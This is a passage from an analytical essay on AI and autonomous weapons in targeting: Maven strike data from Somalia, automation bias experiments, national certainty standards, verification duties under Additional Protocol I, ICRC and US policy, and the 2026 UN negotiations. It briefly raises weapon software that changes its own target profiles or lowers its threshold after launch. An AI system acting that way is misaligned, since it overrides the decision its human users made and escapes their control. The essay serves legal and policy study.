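The Kabul case leaves open whether AI reduces harm over a whole campaign. In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published a study of American strikes in Somalia. Maven's image-recognition software arrived at an air base there in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compares Airwars' records for the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the last row follows:

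| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the extra strikes, and about 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike.

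The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven to slightly over one in five, but the numbers are so small that this could easily be chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine.

A before-and-after comparison also can't separate Maven's effect from the effects of other changes. In 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. The looser rules were already in force for roughly the last eight months of the "before" period, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

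Shabibi acknowledges these other causes and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. That information would allow a much better test, comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. Without it, the study can't show that Maven caused the deaths. It does support his more modest conclusion that there is no evidence AI reduced harm, and people who say that AI makes targeting more precise should be able to provide it.

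Bot Mutiny notes that the article includes no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir, which joined Project Maven after Google left in 2018, said its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted statement gives no figures. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, because their early training footage came from there.

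Updating the study will be difficult. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command has counted at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 but stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025.

A strike in Syria shows how better detection can lead to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Shabibi writes that during the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that the military's human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, people misidentified the men in a vehicle that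 Maven had correctly detected, and the men would probably have got home if the software had missed it too.

### Whether a closer view prevents wrongful attacks

Several of these mistakes might not have happened if someone had seen the target more clearly. First-person-view drones give their pilots a very clear view through live video from the drone's camera, often until impact.

Yet these drones have killed many civilians. In January 2025 they caused 27% of civilian deaths and 30% of civilian injuries in Ukraine, according to UN monitors cited by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. The ICRC's *Eyes in the sky, weapons in hand* (2026) describes them as a growing challenge to protecting civilians.

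Many of the attacks were evidently deliberate. *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a steep rise since early 2024 in the use of small drones to kill civilians on purpose. Its examples include Russian video of a drone chasing a man at a market in Kherson, Ukraine, in August 2026. Swissinfo cites a report that Russian pilots in Kherson used commercial drones to drop explosives on cyclists, pedestrians and bus passengers.

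A clear view can prevent an honest mistake, but it also helps a pilot who wants to kill civilians. The UN percentages don't separate mistakes from deliberate killings, so they can't serve as an error rate for human pilots. Counting every wrongful attack, rather than only misidentifications, would make people look much worse. That difference doesn't by itself support Arkin's argument that robots would not commit atrocities, because an autonomous drone sent to the same market with a profile for "person" would kill the same people on its users' instructions.

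### Why a human check may add less than it seems

If machines and people make different mistakes, a person who reviews a machine's choices should catch many of them. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when one's job is to correct it. Crootof cites the crew of the USS Vincennes, who she says trusted a display that labelled an airliner as a fighter. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 is a better example because the machine, not the crew, made the original mistake.

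Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, published experiments in 2024 on how a robot's advice affects people's identification of targets. Volunteers on a simulated drone mission saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as an ally or an enemy, and then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot then gave a random answer. When it differed from theirs, the volunteers changed their answer 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

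The volunteers were not soldiers and were relying on a faint memory, so someone who can replay a video might be less easily swayed. Training may also help. In another 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much.

Even so, a reviewer's deference to the machine could cancel much of the benefit of a check. Suppose a machine selects 100 targets and ten are wrong. A reviewer who judged each target independently might notice eight of the errors, leaving two. If the reviewer gave way in two-thirds of those eight disagreements, as in Holbrook's second experiment, only about three errors would be corrected and seven would remain.

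The reviewer is also unlikely to notice eight if both rely on the same poor image. A blurred sickle may look like a rifle to software and to a person for the same reason. A check is most useful when the reviewer has information the machine lacks and can share it in time. In another of Lewis's Afghan cases, American snipers shot a man who climbed out of a ditch after a firefight with what looked like a weapon in his hand. The Afghan police beside them realised he was a local farmer only after he was dead.

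## How certain an attacker must be and who must check

The snipers were wrong about the Afghan farmer they shot, but they broke the law of war only if they did too little to find out who he was before they fired. They should have asked the police beside them if they had time, but they may not have had time if he seemed about to shoot.

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that no other rule of the Protocol protects it. This duty also binds states outside the treaty as customary law. An early draft would have required attackers to *ensure* this, but the negotiating states thought that was unrealistic. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military and humanitarian considerations. A commander may consider that a closer look would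 endanger a patrol, or that another unit needs the only drone.

During the negotiations in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could take such precautions. The British military manual now applies the duty to everyone from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, provided he has some discretion over the attack. An autonomous weapon has no legal duties of its own, so the dispute is about how much of the checking its users can leave to it.

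The duty also continues until the attack. In the British manual's example, an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit inside has moved elsewhere. Under the Norwegian manual, soldiers who lose sight of a person they intend to attack must identify that person again. By the same logic, a drone that loses a vehicle behind trees and finds a similar one a minute later would have to identify it from scratch.

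### How much doubt is too much

The presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt comes from Article 50(1) of the Protocol, and Article 52(3) contains a similar one for objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt it takes. The ICRC's official commentary of 1987 would have attackers seek more information even if their doubt is slight. Sari notes that many lawyers reject this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete, and he collects the standards that several countries use instead:

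| Country | Standard | Can it become a number? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A person gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" | Not directly |
| Norway | The target must be more likely than not to be lawful | Yes, above 50% |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" | Not directly, but presumably well above 50% |
| United States | An honest belief in good faith, based on more than "mere speculation" | No |

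Small errors in the arithmetic can decide whether an attack meets these standards. In the invented example of the person digging beside a road, the probability of "hostile" fell from 84% to 48% once the software stopped treating the digging and the long object as independent clues. The Norwegian standard would permit an attack at 84% but not at 48%.

The American standard is the hardest to apply to a machine, because it describes a state of mind. Software has no beliefs, so the belief must be the commander's. But when the weapon takes off, the commander can have a belief only about the kind of target it will attack, since nobody yet knows which particular target it will find. The US manual does rule out targeting someone solely for being male and of military age.

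NATO's definition of positive identification also requires "reasonable certainty". In 2019, Michael Schauss and Michael Schmitt, one of the two lawyers who defended autonomous weapons in *Out of the Loop*, argued that such standards are policies for applying the law and do not show how certain the law requires an attacker to be. An army can therefore demand more certainty than the law requires, and relax that demand later without breaking the law.

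### Why many lawyers reject a fixed threshold

Schmitt and Schauss think the certainty an attacker needs depends on how much the attack would achieve and how much harm a mistake would do, so no single level is correct. Sari agrees and calls the search for a fixed threshold misconceived. An expert manual on air warfare also gives no figure, and its test is whether a reasonable attacker would hold back.

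This reasoning is close to that of a loss table, which weighs the cost of each possible mistake. If the only two possibilities are a lawful target and a civilian, attacking has the lower expected loss when:

probability of a lawful target > loss from killing a civilian ÷ (loss from killing a civilian + loss from sparing an enemy)

Suppose the loss from killing a civilian is always 20. With invented figures for the other loss, the required certainty varies enormously:

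| Situation | Loss from sparing an enemy | Certainty required |
|---|---|---|
| Possible gunman walking away from the fighting | 2 | 91% |
| Possible gunman near a patrol | 5 | 80% |
| Possible bomber approaching a barracks | 20 | 50% |
| Possible bomber approaching a crowded airport | 80 | 20% |

In the last row, following the formula would mean killing someone who is 80% likely to be a civilian. The Norwegian standard would forbid that. It would also have forbidden the 2021 Kabul strike under the less alarming set of invented figures, which gave a 36% chance that the car was a bomber's. Lawyers who favour a flexible standard can reject the formula's answer, but they still need a minimum level of certainty below which no military advantage can justify an attack. Otherwise, attackers could disregard the presumption of civilian status whenever they were frightened enough.

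A soldier can apply a flexible standard of certainty without putting a figure on it, but for an autonomous weapon someone has to set a numerical threshold before launch. A single threshold high enough for a gunman who is walking away would keep the weapon from attacking many lawful targets. Designers could set different thresholds for different areas and types of target, but they would have to foresee the situations, and the weapon would have to recognise which one it was in.

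A threshold also applies to every target the weapon meets. Suppose an army sets it at 95%, the software's confidence scores are accurate, and the weapons attack 200 targets that only just pass. About ten will be the wrong targets. Each attack might satisfy even the French standard, yet the commander would know before launch roughly how many mistakes to expect. The national standards apply to one attack at a time and do not cover whether that total is acceptable.

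### The four parts of checking a target

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, approaches the problem by dividing verification into four tasks:

1. gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings;
2. judging how reliable that information is;
3. deciding whether the law allows an attack on such a target;
4. confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one that passed the earlier checks.

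In a planned NATO air strike, different people help verify the target at different times. Analysts compile a file on a building, and others check how old and accurate the sources are. Targeting staff and lawyers decide whether the building is a military objective, perhaps weeks before the attack. Finally, the pilot confirms that the building below is the one in the file. Sari argues that the duty to verify is incomplete until the pilot has done this.

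This follows from his view that the duty concerns the actual target, not its category. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but that doesn't establish whether the shape a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. He relies partly on the wording of the Protocol, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and partly on court rulings. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried General Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges found no credible evidence of military targets there and did not accept the possibility that enemy forces were somewhere inside the walls as a defence.

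When a weapon searches for its own target, its users can finish the third task in advance for a category of target, but the fourth has to wait until the weapon finds something. Sari concludes that the machine performs part of the verification and that its users must make sure it can do so well enough. He does not conclude that such weapons are unlawful.

The same problem affects the rule against excessive harm to civilians. A commander can't weigh the value of destroying a launcher against the danger to its neighbours without knowing where the launcher is. Sari sees three ways to deal with this:

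- The weapon can send what it has found to a person, which slows the attack and requires a working radio link.
- Software can make the judgment itself, though Sari reports near-universal agreement that this rule is among the hardest to apply and that current AI is not up to it.
- The weapon can break off whenever it detects civilians or civilian property nearby.

The last of these requires the least capable technology, but it would rule out many attacks in a town, where civilian property is almost everywhere.

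### From the Harpy to the SPICE-250

How much checking the machine does depends on the weapon. Sari compares a weapon modelled on the Harpy, the drone that searches for radar signals, with one modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, which added automatic target recognition in 2019. Before the strike, the bomb's software learns what a type of target looks like, then compares that with the view from its camera.

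In normal use, the pilot chooses the type of target and assigns a particular one to each bomb. If a bomb can't find its target, Rafael leaves it to the user's own rules whether it may attack something else. In 2019 the company mentioned automatic selection of a second target as a possible later upgrade. Sari therefore imagines a more independent version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and divides its attacks among the targets.

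| Task | Harpy | Sari's version of the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library, and the drone detects signals | People define the target profiles, and the weapon detects objects |
| Judging reliability | People set the required match, and the drone applies it | People set the required match, and the weapon applies it to several target types |
| Deciding what the law allows | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the software later changes its own profiles |
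| Confirming the individual target | The drone, from the radar's transmission | The weapon, from appearance, followed by tracking until impact |

People make the legal decision in advance in both cases, but confirming the target is much harder for the second weapon. The Harpy detects the hostile transmission, which in Sari's account is the feature that defines the category of lawful targets. The second weapon detects shapes and textures, which are proxies, so its confirmation is only as reliable as the link between looking like a self-propelled gun and being one.

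The second weapon must also follow its chosen object until it strikes. If it swaps two tracks on the way, it will hit a different vehicle from the one it verified. Finally, Sari worries about software that keeps learning after launch. If it changed its own profile or lowered its threshold, it would no longer be applying the decision people made. Rafael describes learning that takes place before the strike, so this is a warning about future designs, not a known fault in the bomb.

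Sari's account slightly oversimplifies how the Harpy identifies targets. A radar signal doesn't show who owns the radar, so the drone can treat a match as hostile only because its users have judged that no friendly or neutral radar of that type is in the area. If they are wrong, the drone will still confirm such a radar as a target.

### The ICRC's case for human judgment

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, accepts that machines can carry out some technical tasks. But it says that people must decide whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective, and that this decision "cannot be delegated to machine processes".

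Sensors do not measure many of the facts that determine whether a person may be attacked. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps legal protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it during the theft. Some states treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, and others only as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may produce much the same sensor data as one about to raise it. The ICRC argues that these judgments depend on context and cannot become numerical values in a target profile. On that view, a 95% threshold is flawed because no percentage can represent these judgments.

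The ICRC reasons that people must complete the legal assessment before launch, because nobody intervenes afterwards. It treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, much as a treaty on landmines applies several of its rules once soldiers lay a mine. The user has to make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. This is realistic only with tight limits, and the ICRC repeats its 2021 call for a treaty to impose them.

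Sari objects that nobody can classify a target that the weapon has not yet found. If people must make every legal assessment before launch, when some are impossible, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The law professors Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Sari thinks the ICRC should therefore give up the claim that machines may never make legal assessments. He argues that the Protocol makes planners and commanders responsible for verification but does not require them to do every step themselves. A weapon that holds fire when its confidence is too low applies the presumption of civilian status, and whether its users set the right confidence threshold is a question about the quality of the system.

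The ICRC has a better answer to this strong objection than Sari allows. Suppose a commander has good evidence that every submarine in a closed stretch of sea belongs to the enemy. The commander then already has good reason to believe that whichever submarine the weapon finds will be a lawful target. Checking every possible target in advance can therefore replace checking the actual one, as long as nothing changes. Sari's objection holds in a town, where no commander could know that much about everything that might match the profile.

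The two positions often lead to the same result in practice. Sari accepts that, other things being equal, the law requires people to check a target if they can feasibly do so more reliably than the machine. The ICRC thinks commanders may have to choose a weapon that allows human intervention if one is available and would reduce harm to civilians.

Sari and the ICRC disagree about cases where there is no time for a human check. If a launcher will drive away in five minutes and a person would need ten to confirm it, Sari would let the weapon carry out all four tasks, provided it can verify targets to the required standard and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. The ICRC would allow the attack only if people had established before launching the weapon that any strike it might make would be lawful. An army could show that it had met Sari's condition only with error rates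 from realistic trials that included civilians, and no army has published such figures for a weapon of this kind.

### The American rules

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The Department of Defense revised it on 25 January 2023, and that version still appears to be in force. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, draft dated 3 November 2026) quotes the 2023 version's definition as the American one. That definition includes weapons that an operator can override. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous", as the SPICE-250 would be in normal use.

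The directive requires an appropriate level of human judgment and realistic testing, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request input from the operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles are exempt from these reviews.

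These reviews happen long before a weapon is used, so they can assess its design and tests but not an individual attack. The directive also sets no minimum level of certainty. An American commander who uses an autonomous weapon must still satisfy the ordinary rule of a good-faith belief, which is hard to apply to a target nobody has identified yet.

### What states have agreed at the United Nations

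Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. A draft that its expert group considered in June 2026 defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. A weapon would still count if people chose the type of target in advance, but not if they chose the specific target or group of targets. The definition would therefore cover the Harpy but not the SPICE-250 in normal use.

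The draft called for human judgment and control, at a level that depends on the weapon and the situation, but not for constant direct control. Several delegations found this too vague. Another clause required commanders to ensure "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean that a person must make each legal assessment, as the ICRC wants, or only that a person must be accountable for it.

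The group adopted its final report on 4 September, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Nearly 130 countries agreed on the text, AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The agreed definition also requires that the weapon be able to attack "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood consider this requirement far too broad, because even a system that shoots down missiles can kill people with falling debris.

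The South Korean magazine 한겨레21, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), reported that wording on human control and protection had dropped out. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made but still called it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

Those negotiations were the main issue at the treaty's review conference in November. By the halfway point, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

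*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how states weakened a proposed mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. In the early hours of 21 November, Russia was still refusing the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it will contain or whether it will be binding. Løvold favours a treaty and blames both countries, though the last objections he reports came from Russia alone.

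For now, each country applies its own standard. A Norwegian and an American commander could require different levels of certainty before launching the same weapon over the same ground, and both could be following their national manuals.
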